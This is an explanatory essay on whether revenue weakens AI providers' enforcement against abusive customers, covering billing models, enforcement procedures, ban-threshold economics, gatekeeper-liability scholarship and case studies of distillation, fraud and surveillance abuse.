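# Revenue conflicts of interest when AI model providers police abusive customers

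## How AI companies sell access and remove abusive customers

AI providers run AI models, which are programs that write text or code in reply to requests, and sell access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the largest providers. Each publishes rules on what customers may do with its models and decides when to remove a customer for breaking them. Some customers use the models to defraud people or break into computers. Many of these customers pay for the service, so removing them can reduce the provider's income. Observers disagree about how much this weakens enforcement. Some expect providers to be lenient with paying customers, while others hold that abusers already cost providers more than they bring in. There is also concern that outside pressure leads providers to ban people who did nothing wrong.

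### Revenue and billing

The revenue at stake has grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Those figures come from its S-1, the registration statement a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. An amended S-1 showed revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

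OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told investors that it took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualized sales at about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are not quite comparable because the companies account for partner sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who put the effect at 6 to 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

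An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive the replies. The provider usually bills by the amount of text processed, so its income rises with every request, harmful or harmless. Usage-based sales supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Providers also sell subscriptions at a flat monthly fee. A subscriber who sends ten times as many requests as another on the same plan pays the same fee but uses far more of the provider's computing power.

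Customers vary widely in size. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" (individuals who buy on a professional scale) each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. Franzen reports that over 1,900 customers brought in $1 million or more, and about 250 of those reached $10 million. Anthropic's quarterly figures add up to roughly $35 billion for those twelve months, so a $10 million customer supplied about 0.03 per cent of the total. Investors would not notice the loss of one ordinary abuser, but they might well notice a rule that drove out a whole class of customers, particularly since much of Anthropic's revenue comes from buyers who have made no long-term commitment, while its contracts for computing can oblige it to pay for years.

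### Who can see the final user

How much a provider knows about the person behind a request depends on how it sold the access. With a subscription, the account holder is normally the person typing, and the provider can connect the conversations to one account.

API customers are often businesses with users of their own. A company might build a tutoring app on OpenAI's models and serve thousands of students through a single account. OpenAI receives the text of the requests and knows which company sent them, but it cannot tell one student from another unless the company helps. The company can do this by sending a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each end user. If it creates the code by scrambling the user's email address, OpenAI can see that one person sent twenty suspicious requests without learning who that person is. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require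 them.

Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, which puts a second large company between Anthropic and the customer. On Bedrock, the marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer holds an account with AWS, and AWS does much of the monitoring. As of November 2026, the terms for AWS's European cloud in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* state that AWS keeps all traffic to two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. AWS staff may read what automated systems flag, and AWS does not share the stored text with the companies that made the models.

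In June, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their requests and the model's replies to Anthropic, which could have people review them (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). For earlier models, the data had stayed with AWS. When it stays there, Anthropic depends on AWS to notice when customers break the rules, and AWS also earns money from the sale.

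Some customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their requests or the model's replies. Automated checks can still run while a request is being processed, but staff cannot look back later to see whether an odd request was part of a pattern. AWS lets eligible customers ask for this term on OpenAI's models, and has granted it to eligible business customers of the two Claude models until the end of 2026.

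A reseller, a business that buys model access and sells it on, can hide the final user from the model provider. Gateways can also make it hard to tell users apart. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software, runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many providers through one connection. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway passes a code for each end user to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta if the developer supplies one. The code must contain no personal information, and for visitors who have not signed in it may identify only a single session. A developer who wants to keep a provider from distinguishing users can omit the code, and the provider then risks cutting off all of that developer's users to stop one.

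### The steps of enforcement

Suppose a small company builds a writing tool on the API for Google's Gemini models, and one of its users starts producing fake letters from banks. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, automated systems scan the traffic for forbidden uses and flag the letters. If the company's project is flagged repeatedly, Google may ask authorised employees to review it. They can read the requests and replies, which Google keeps for 55 days, and they either confirm or correct the automated decision.

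Google may then email the company to ask what the tool is for and how to bring it within the rules. It may also limit the company's API use or temporarily suspend its access. Permanent closure is "a last resort" for serious violations, and it can extend to the customer's other Google services. Customers notified of a suspension or closure also receive a link to appeal.

Other providers follow a similar sequence of steps. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, chiefly to catch dangerous work in biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. If the organisation has supplied safety identifiers for its users, OpenAI can block the individual user instead, and it can also delay a reply while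 it runs further checks. OpenAI currently has no way to lift a block on an identifier. In its rules on hacking, OpenAI warns that everyone in an organisation without identifiers may temporarily lose access.

AWS first emails the account holder with questions, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't answer. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeatedly violating its usage policy and opening an account from a country it does not serve. A banned customer must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's Safeguards team then investigates the case, and Anthropic says the same team designs the systems that detect violations. Each company hears appeals against its own decisions, and OpenAI accepts them for warnings as well as lost access.

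The providers keep a great deal of discretion, and none of these policies specifies how much abuse leads to a ban. Google and AWS describe nearly every measure as something they may do, and neither commits to suspending an account after a set number of violations. OpenAI's seven-day period is closer to a fixed rule, but the company says its criteria may change.

### Missed abusers and wrongful bans

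Enforcement can fail by leaving an abuser in place or by removing a customer who broke no rule, which is called a wrongful ban. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable because the evidence is seldom conclusive. For example, a request for a sample phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password, may come from a criminal or from an office manager who wants to train staff.

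The ban threshold is how likely abuse must appear before the provider removes an account. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to abusers. If it bans only accounts that look at least 90 per cent likely to be abusive, it might remove 600 abusers and 30 honest customers. If it lowers the threshold to 50 per cent, it might remove 850 abusers, which cuts the number it misses from 400 to 150 but raises wrongful bans from 30 to 150. To reduce both missed abusers and wrongful bans, the provider needs better evidence, which it might get from a way to tell users apart or from more time for each review.

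The right threshold for banning an account depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *H* be the harm from leaving an abuser in place, *W* the harm from a wrongful ban, and *p* the probability that a given account is abusive. Keeping the account carries an expected harm of *pH*, and banning it an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, so a ban does less harm when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *H*). If the errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed abuser does nine times as much harm as a wrongful ban, it falls to 10 per cent. Providers do not publish such a calculation, and *H* is very hard to estimate, but any enforcement policy implies some judgement about how the two harms compare.

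### Conflict of interest and the two kinds of abuse

A conflict of interest exists when the party that must judge a case earns more from one verdict than from the other, however honest that party is. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's lawsuit even if nobody doubts the judge's integrity. At an AI provider, the employee who reviews a flagged account may not know what the customer pays. But managers decide how many reviewers to hire, how long a review may take and how much doubt should count in the customer's favour, and they have a budget to consider when they do. They can lean towards the profitable answer while sincerely believing that they are being fair. A provider that fears a scandal more than the loss of a subscriber has the opposite incentive, to ban too readily.

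Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives Anthropic a reason to care about harm to outsiders, but the company decides how to balance these interests.

The strength of the conflict depends on whom the abuse harms. Some abuse harms the provider itself, such as when a customer pays with a stolen card or shares one flat-fee subscription among dozens of people who use it day and night. The provider loses money for as long as such an account stays open, so enforcing its rules also serves its financial interest.

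Other abuse harms only third parties, people who are neither the provider nor its customer. Anthropic warned investors that people could misuse its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Suppose a fraudster spends $2,000 a month on an API, pays every bill on time and takes $50,000 a month from victims. The provider's accounts show a good customer and none of the victims' losses. Some of that harm may affect the provider through lawsuits, regulatory action or bad publicity. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic on subjects including product safety and security, according to Franzen, though the demand did not establish any wrongdoing. The seriousness of the conflict depends largely on how much of the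 harm reaches the provider, and how soon.

### Other intermediaries and proposed remedies

AI providers are a recent example of an intermediary, a company that wrongdoers need and that could refuse to serve them. Advertising networks earn money from the ads they show, including ads for scams, while the people who respond to the scams bear the loss. Payment processors collect fees on sales by fraudulent shops as well as honest ones. Telephone carriers can earn money by carrying unwanted, illegal automated calls. Web hosts rent server space to sites that imitate banks to steal customers' savings. These businesses have faced this conflict of interest for much longer than AI companies, so they offer more evidence about what changes an intermediary's conduct.

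Governments have tried several remedies. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before or while serving them. IT Brew (2025) quoted a comparison between such rules and OpenAI's identity check, which verifies organisations rather than their individual users. A liability-shift rule moves the cost of harm from the victim to an intermediary. Transparency reporting means regularly publishing enforcement figures, such as Anthropic's count of 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026.

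## The view that revenue weakens enforcement

The argument that revenue makes providers too lenient rests on four premises:

1. Abusive customers pay the provider.
2. Most of the harm they do falls on outsiders.
3. The provider sets its own ban threshold.
4. Outsiders cannot see where the provider has set it.

If these premises hold, a provider that follows its financial interest will set the threshold for banning customers too high, and will keep some whom it would ban if it had to count everyone's losses. Legal scholars and economists worked out most of this reasoning for accountants, internet service providers and online marketplaces, so anyone applying it to AI providers has to check the premises again.

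### Gatekeepers

The usual way to deter wrongdoing is to punish the wrongdoer. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should also hold people responsible for misconduct they could have prevented, even if they were not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Kraakman's "gatekeepers" are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud that depends on audited accounts by refusing to sign them.

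Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued for treating internet service providers this way. People who write computer viruses are hard to trace, and those the police catch can rarely pay for damage that may run into billions of dollars. A provider is easy to find and can look for suspicious patterns of use, much as a bank watches for purchases that suggest a stolen card.

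They use the example of a delivery driver to illustrate the problem of wrongdoers who cannot pay. If the driver can pay for any accident, the driver and the retailer will agree on who inspects the van and who carries the risk. If the driver has no savings, the retailer benefits from leaving the risk with the driver. Victims can then recover very little, and the retailer has less reason to inspect the van. An AI provider whose customer is an anonymous fraudster abroad is in much the same position as the retailer.

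A company that can stop misconduct may still have little reason to do so. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they must monitor. For example, an auditor who refuses to sign a client's accounts may lose that client. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes this financial dependence as a well-recognised flaw.

### Whether the premises hold for AI providers

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, describe how wrongdoers bring money to online platforms. A drug dealer who uses a free social network adds to the audience that advertisers pay to reach, while a fraudster who buys advertisements pays the platform directly. Customers who abuse an AI provider's API also pay directly, but the provider makes no money from those who use stolen cards or from subscribers whose use costs it more than their monthly fee.

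Companies often have commercial reasons to protect their own customers, so it matters whether most of the harm falls on outsiders. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose work Spier and Van Loo discuss, argued that manufacturers would make many products safer even without liability, because buyers will pay more for a safe product. Their argument works only when the buyer is the person at risk. Spier and Van Loo call victims "involuntary bystanders" when they could not have avoided the harm by staying off the platform, such as a celebrity whose face appears in a fake sexual video. They compare a platform where this happens to a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood and has little financial reason to stop.

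Someone who loses money to an AI-written phishing email is a bystander in the same sense. Even a victim who is the provider's customer has no particular reason to cancel, because the email seldom shows which company's model wrote it.

The published policies of Google, OpenAI and AWS strongly indicate that providers set their own thresholds. Hamdani observed in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (2002) that internet service providers clearly have the technical power to cut off a user, but have difficulty telling legitimate activity from illegitimate. An outsider cannot easily check that judgement without seeing the evidence.

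*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a model in which secrecy weakens a platform's incentive to look for abusers. Shoppers on an online marketplace pay more for goods if they can see that it checks sellers thoroughly, so the marketplace can charge sellers more. If the checks are hidden, the marketplace can save money by cutting them without any immediate fall in prices, even when shoppers fully understand the danger.

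Bystanders buy nothing from AI providers, so they could not reward a careful one with their business. Better information might still let regulators or other customers put pressure on a careless one. Anthropic's count of 11.4 million banned accounts is of little help to them, since it does not show how much evidence each ban required or how many abusers remain.

### A model of the ban threshold

The formula *W*/(*W* + *H*) gives the threshold that does the least harm overall, but it does not separate the provider's losses from other people's. A fuller model needs six quantities, and *H* now means only the harm to third parties:

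- *p* is the probability that a customer is abusive.
- *m* is the provider's margin, which is what remains of the customer's payments after the cost of serving them.
- *v* is a legitimate customer's own benefit from the service, beyond what they pay.
- *H* is the harm that an abuser does to third parties.
- *K* is the provider's own cost from an abuser, such as staff time spent on complaints.
- *s* is the share of *H* that the provider ends up bearing, through lawsuits, fines or lost business.

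All amounts cover the time the account would stay open without a ban. If the provider keeps the account, it earns *m* whoever the customer is, and it expects to lose *p*(*sH* + *K*). Banning the account is therefore more profitable than keeping it when *p* is greater than *m*/(*sH* + *K*).

Whether a ban is right depends on everyone's gains and losses except the abuser's own gain. Keeping the account brings the provider *m* and, with probability 1 − *p*, brings an honest customer *v*. The expected harm to third parties and the provider together is *p*(*H* + *K*). A ban is right when that harm exceeds *m* + (1 − *p*)*v*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than (*m* + *v*)/(*H* + *K* + *v*).

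In an invented example, the margin is $2,000, the benefit to an honest customer is $4,000, the third-party harm is $50,000 and the cost to the provider is $1,000. The right threshold is then $6,000 divided by $55,000, or about 11 per cent. That is low enough that roughly eight out of nine customers banned at the threshold are innocent. The model leaves out that a real provider could often ask questions or limit the account first.

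The provider's own threshold depends on how much of the third-party harm it bears:

| Share of third-party harm borne by the provider (*s*) | Provider's total cost from an abuser (*sH* + *K*) | Provider's ban threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000 | 100% |
| 20% | $11,000 | 18% |
| 35% | $18,500 | 11% |
| 100% | $51,000 | 4% |

The provider breaks even on a known abuser if it bears 2 per cent of the harm, and profits if it bears less. If it bears 20 per cent, it removes proven abusers but keeps customers who are between 11 and 18 per cent likely to be abusive, who do more harm than good on average. The provider's threshold for removing customers matches the right one when it bears about 35 per cent of the harm.

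If the provider bears all the harm, it makes the opposite mistake and bans customers who are between 4 and 11 per cent likely to be abusive, although they do more good than harm on average. It does this because it doesn't bear the $4,000 that an honest customer loses from a wrongful ban. If *v* were zero, the provider would choose the right threshold.

These figures do not show which mistake AI providers are making now. Finding out would require an estimate of *s*, which probably varies a great deal. A hospital attack that investigators trace to a particular model could cost the model's provider far more than a thousand small frauds that nobody traces.

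### How much exposure is too much

Hamdani gives an example of an institution ignoring its users' losses. In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale University because students were using the university's network to reach Napster, a music-sharing service. Yale blocked Napster immediately. The students lost something they valued, but Yale earned nothing from their use of Napster and faced a lawsuit.

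Hamdani argues that auction websites are in a different position because their fees rise with the price of each sale. A site that removes a legitimate item loses income, so it has some reason to be careful. An AI provider that charges by use is more like an auction site than like Yale. Hamdani suggests making businesses of this kind liable for users' misconduct but setting the penalty below the full harm. In the worked example, a penalty of about 35 per cent of the harm would have the right effect if the provider bore no other part of the harm.

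Lichtman and Posner object that Hamdani misdescribes the problem. In almost any market, some buyers would have paid more than the price, so the seller does not capture the full value of the sale. A service provider that wanted more of that value could raise its prices. Lichtman and Posner are more concerned about the benefits that internet users bring to other people, such as online merchants and friends. They would subsidise access rather than let service providers take less care, just as towns enforce the health code even though restaurants bring trade to their neighbours.

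Higher prices may work badly when a company cannot tell honest customers from abusers. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) warned that they could drive out only the law-abiding clients. For example, an honest customer who gained $4,000 from the service would have no reason to pay an extra $5,000 for it, while a fraudster who expected to take $50,000 from victims would probably pay.

Hua and Spier find a pattern similar to the threshold model's, but their platform chooses how much to spend on detecting harmful firms instead of how much evidence to require. If those firms cannot pay for the harm they do and the platform is not liable, the platform spends nothing on detection, because harmful firms pay it the same price as safe ones. It starts spending only when the damages it expects to pay for a harmful firm exceed that price. It spends too little when liability is low and can spend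 too much when liability is high, so the best level of liability is often less than the full harm.

They stop short of full liability for a different reason from Hamdani's. They count a harmful firm's own gains in the total that society should maximise, and the platform ignores those gains when it blocks the firm. The threshold model excludes an abuser's gains, which seems more suitable for fraud.

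The two accounts also differ on mistakes. Hua and Spier find that when the platform can block safe firms by accident, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because mistakes cost the platform revenue and make it less willing to search. But the price in their basic model already captures a safe firm's entire gain, so *v* is effectively zero. A small company whose only product depends on one provider's AI model could lose far more from a ban than the provider would, and full liability would then carry the risk that worried Hamdani.

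### How revenue affects decisions inside a company

A provider's threshold for acting on suspected abuse can rise without anyone deciding to tolerate fraud. Sales staff, for instance, may have targets for the accounts they manage. When the abuse team flags one of those accounts, the salesperson has a reason to call the customer, get an innocent explanation and argue for it. The people whom the customer may be defrauding have nobody to argue for them. A reviewer who hears mostly from the customer's side might put the chance of abuse at 10 per cent when a fuller inquiry would have put it at 40 per cent.

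Staffing can matter even more, because a provider cannot ban abusers it never finds. Suppose an extra reviewer costs $150,000 a year and finds 60 abusers the provider would otherwise miss. If the provider bears 5 per cent of the third-party harm in the earlier example, each removal saves it $1,500. All 60 save it $90,000, which is less than the reviewer costs. Counting everyone's losses, each removal saves $49,000, and all 60 save about $2.9 million. The provider would ban any of these abusers if it were given proof, but it has no financial reason to pay for the search. Slow reviews have a similar effect, since a customer who waits three weeks for a decision can keep paying the provider and defrauding people in the meantime.

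Large accounts may get special treatment. A company might require a senior manager's approval before suspending a customer who spends more than a certain amount. A sensible reason for this is that a large customer may have thousands of users who did nothing wrong. But the manager may also be responsible for revenue, and small customers do not get the extra review. Hua and Spier warn of a related danger, that a platform would have a stronger incentive to keep detected wrongdoers if it could charge them a higher price instead of blocking them.

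Providers also write the rules, and they can write them narrowly. A provider might forbid customers to create malware but allow tools that send thousands of personalised messages a day, although fraudsters want both. Customers who follow the rules do not count as abusers, even if their messages do great harm, so the provider can enforce every rule without preventing that harm. Tuch notes that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and narrow rules would suit a company with that priority.

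A company can also limit what it sees. Lichtman and Posner mention taxi businesses that incorporate each cab separately, and they urge courts to be sceptical when a business says it could not detect wrongdoing because of a limit it chose. Zero data retention is such a limit, but customers can have good privacy reasons for wanting it, so offering it is weak evidence that a provider wants to avoid knowing about abuse.

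### Protecting innocent customers or protecting revenue

A provider accused of leniency can answer that it demands strong evidence in order to protect innocent customers, and sometimes it will be right. Lichtman and Posner give the example of crank telephone calls. A telephone company could reduce them by monitoring calling patterns more closely, but this would intrude on people's privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls, and crank calls do too little harm to justify it. In the threshold model, a small *H* and a large *v* produce a high threshold even when everyone's losses count, so a high threshold is poor evidence of a conflict of interest.

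If the threshold rises with what the customer pays, that is stronger evidence that revenue is weakening enforcement. A provider that wanted to protect its revenue would give its margin a great deal of weight. That margin doesn't directly affect the strength of the evidence or how much an honest customer would lose, which are the factors a provider would consider if it wanted to protect the innocent.

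Suppose two customers differ only in the margin they bring the provider, $2,000 for one and $10,000 for the other. If the provider bears 20 per cent of the third-party harm, its threshold for a ban is 18 per cent for the smaller customer and 91 per cent for the larger. The right threshold also rises, from 11 to 25 per cent, because wrongly banning the larger customer costs the provider more, and the provider's losses count. A small difference in treatment would therefore be weak evidence of a conflict of interest. But if a provider needed near-certainty to ban the larger customer and only modest suspicion to ban the smaller one, concern for innocent customers would be an unlikely explanation.

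The comparison also shows why no single level of exposure leads a provider to treat every customer correctly. A provider that bears 35 per cent of the harm treats the smaller customer correctly but keeps the larger one until abuse is 54 per cent likely.

Large customers usually differ from small ones in more than what they pay. They tend to have more users who would suffer from a ban, the provider may know them better, and they may be able to do more harm. A fair test of whether revenue weakens enforcement would compare accounts with similar evidence against them and similar consequences if the provider gets it wrong. A written rule that sets tolerance by revenue would largely avoid the need for such a comparison, because a company worried about innocent users could have set tolerance by number of users instead. Meta's treatment of large advertisers is one place to look for such a rule.

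A provider that treats large and small customers equally may still be letting revenue weaken its enforcement. Most accounts bring in so little of a large provider's revenue that it may have no reason to favour any one of them, but it could still save money by keeping its abuse team small or its rules loose for everybody. Comparing types of abuse might reveal this. If revenue is weakening enforcement, a provider would probably act faster against customers who pay with stolen cards, which costs it money, than against customers who are just as clearly defrauding outsiders.

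## The view that providers already gain by removing abusers

The opposing view is that abusers make bad customers. They run up bills they never pay, steal other customers' login details and copy the provider's models. The scandals they cause attract regulators, upset employees and put off business customers who pay far more than the abusers do. On this view, a provider that cared only about profit would already spend heavily on finding and removing abusers, so a law requiring this would achieve little.

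The economist David S. Evans developed this argument for platforms such as exchanges, search engines and social networks in *Governing Bad Behavior by Users of Multi-Sided Platforms*. These businesses create value by bringing people together, and bad behaviour by some members can spoil the community for the rest. A marketplace full of dishonest sellers, for example, loses its buyers. Platforms therefore often develop ways to govern their users out of pure self-interest. Courts and legislatures reasoned similarly, according to Spier and Van Loo. They speculated that platforms had enough market incentive to police bad actors voluntarily, so liability seemed unnecessary.

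The argument applies less well to AI providers, because API customers do not interact with one another. An accountant who uses Claude to check a spreadsheet gets the same help whether or not another customer is writing phishing emails. Abusers can still hurt other customers by stealing their credentials or using up scarce computing power.

People who hold this view usually accept an exception for harm to outsiders. Evans writes that private incentives may not limit harmful behaviour enough, and that governments may need to strengthen them. *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* holds that platforms are usually best placed to balance their users' interests, but that markets can fail when the harm falls on others. Much of the disagreement is about how large this exception is for AI.

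In the threshold model, a ban is profitable when the probability of abuse exceeds *m*/(*sH* + *K*), so the provider's incentive to ban depends on how much of the loss from abuse it bears. Suppose a customer runs up a $5,000 bill, of which $3,000 covers computing and $2,000 is margin. If the card turns out to be stolen, the provider must refund the $5,000 and spends another $1,000 on staff time, so its own cost, *K*, is $6,000. The provider then gains by banning any such customer who is more than a third likely to be an abuser, even if it bears none of the harm to third parties. If the card is good, *K* is only the $1,000 of staff time. That is less than the margin, so a provider that bears none of the harm to third parties would profit from keeping a customer it knew to be a fraudster.

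### Copied models and fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets capabilities that another company spent heavily to develop, and can then sell them to the same customers.

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese laboratories had made over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests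 from unrelated customers.

The copying then grew, or Anthropic became better at noticing it. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, the company blamed seven Chinese laboratories for further campaigns and gave totals for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
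| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Besides closing accounts, Anthropic has built automated detectors for this kind of traffic and changed how Claude presents its reasoning so that copied answers are less useful for training. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that appear to resell access or to operate from countries it does not serve. The self-interest argument predicts this kind of effort, because a laboratory that copies Claude threatens Anthropic's future sales even if it pays its bills. Anthropic also gives the public reason that copied models may lack Claude's safeguards. It used the February findings to argue for controls on chip exports.

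Anthropic had a strong financial incentive to stop the copying, but it still counted 151 million exchanges in three months. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An abuser's continued presence on a service is therefore weak evidence that the provider wanted the money.

Google (2026) also reported in February that private companies around the world had frequently tried to copy its Gemini models, and said that it had disabled accounts. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, one attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English used over 100,000 prompts, and Google's systems countered it automatically.

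### Heavy use of flat-fee subscriptions

Providers can also lose money on customers who pay on time. In early 2026 some subscribers to Claude and Gemini connected their accounts to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. An agent can use far more computing power than a person typing, but the subscriber pays the same monthly fee.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester ran OpenClaw on a Claude Max subscription until Anthropic stopped covering that use in April. The same use then cost $25 to $50 a day, according to Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*. That is $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month, although Anthropic's cost of supplying the service may have been lower.

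Anthropic has given more than one reason for these limits. When it first blocked outside tools from using subscription logins, its engineer Thariq Shihipar mainly cited technical instability, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. In its April email to customers, Anthropic cited limited capacity, according to the Forrester analyst. Customers could keep using the tools if they paid for the extra use separately, according to a copy of that email in the forum post *Tell HN*. In its *Legal and compliance* rules, Anthropic says that advertised limits for individual plans "assume ordinary, individual usage".

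In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools on paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). It allowed the tools once it could limit or charge for their use, which suggests that its main concern was the demand on its computers.

Google's motive is harder to establish. In mid-February, it blocked subscribers who used OpenClaw and gave them no warning, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal website. In a Google forum thread called *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, users quoted the terms of Antigravity, Google's coding product, which treat use with outside products as abuse or disruption of the service. That rule could reflect a worry about cost, security or reliability.

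OpenAI, by contrast, made a selling point of letting customers use their subscriptions with outside tools, which Anthropic treated as a breach of its rules. According to the same timeline, in about February OpenAI let people use subscriptions to Codex, its coding assistant, with several such tools. By May it was courting the heavy users whom Anthropic had restricted, Axios reported.

In the threshold model, a subscriber who costs more to serve than the monthly fee has a negative margin, so the provider gains by ending that use even if the subscriber harms nobody else. Strict enforcement against such subscribers shows that providers respond to costs, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a profitable customer who defrauds strangers.

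### Scams, surveillance and influence operations

Anthropic's September report offers better evidence on that point. It describes abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of its seven subjects. In the other six (fraud, hacking, surveillance, influence operations, dangerous biology and conventional weapons), the main or likely victims are outsiders.

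A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from invented people on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Once users had used up their message allowance, they had to pay to send more. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies.

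Anthropic also removed an account behind a service for manipulating voters in Malaysia, which it linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The service ran about a thousand fake social media accounts and a fake news site, but Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to genuine communities. In June the company banned an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the project to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor, and caught it at the pilot stage.

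In Mali, the ban came too late to prevent the harm. One subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The intelligence service runs the system on its own premises with other AI models, so closing the account ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance. Banned customers can also return. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of losing its accounts.

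OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar cases, including romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations, one of which the company links to China. OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes help each other. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. A victim who discovered the deception would have had trouble deciding which company to blame, so any one provider is likely to bear less of the harm.

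### How far the case studies support the argument

In these cases, Anthropic investigated operations that were doing it little direct financial damage, which is evidence against the idea that providers ignore abuse whenever the harm falls on others. It also published some unflattering findings, including an admission that its safeguards had failed to refuse many requests from two Iranian units for surveillance software.

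These bans are a weaker test of whether a provider will give up revenue. The Malian consultant was a single subscriber, and an Iranian who built phishing and spying tools used free accounts, so banning them cost Anthropic almost nothing. Many of the other abusers were in China, Russia or Iran, where Anthropic does not offer its service, so it could ban them for their location alone, without deciding how much evidence of abuse was enough.

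The dating-app studio was a heavier user, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for it in two weeks. At an assumed price of half a cent per message, those would have cost about $12,000. Anthropic does not say what the studio paid, and some of the bill may have gone unpaid because the studio got access through resellers and throwaway accounts.

This case also shows how a provider can protect outsiders while protecting itself. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to the kind of proxy networks that laboratories use to copy Claude. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its broader detection of account abuse. A fraudster who opened one account in a supported country under a real name and paid with a valid card would show far fewer signs of account abuse.

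Selected cases can't show how many abusers of that sort remain. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel examples and says they "aren't typical misuse". A provider that describes 30 operations it stopped might have ten more among its paying customers, or several thousand. Independent reviewers could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of paying accounts, with enough large customers to compare with small ones. But they would need access to private conversations, and they would find little to examine in accounts with zero data retention.

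Anthropic has searched more systematically in one narrow area. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use. A similar search among profitable customers in countries where Anthropic does sell access would test the self-interest argument more directly.

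### Reputation and the stock listing

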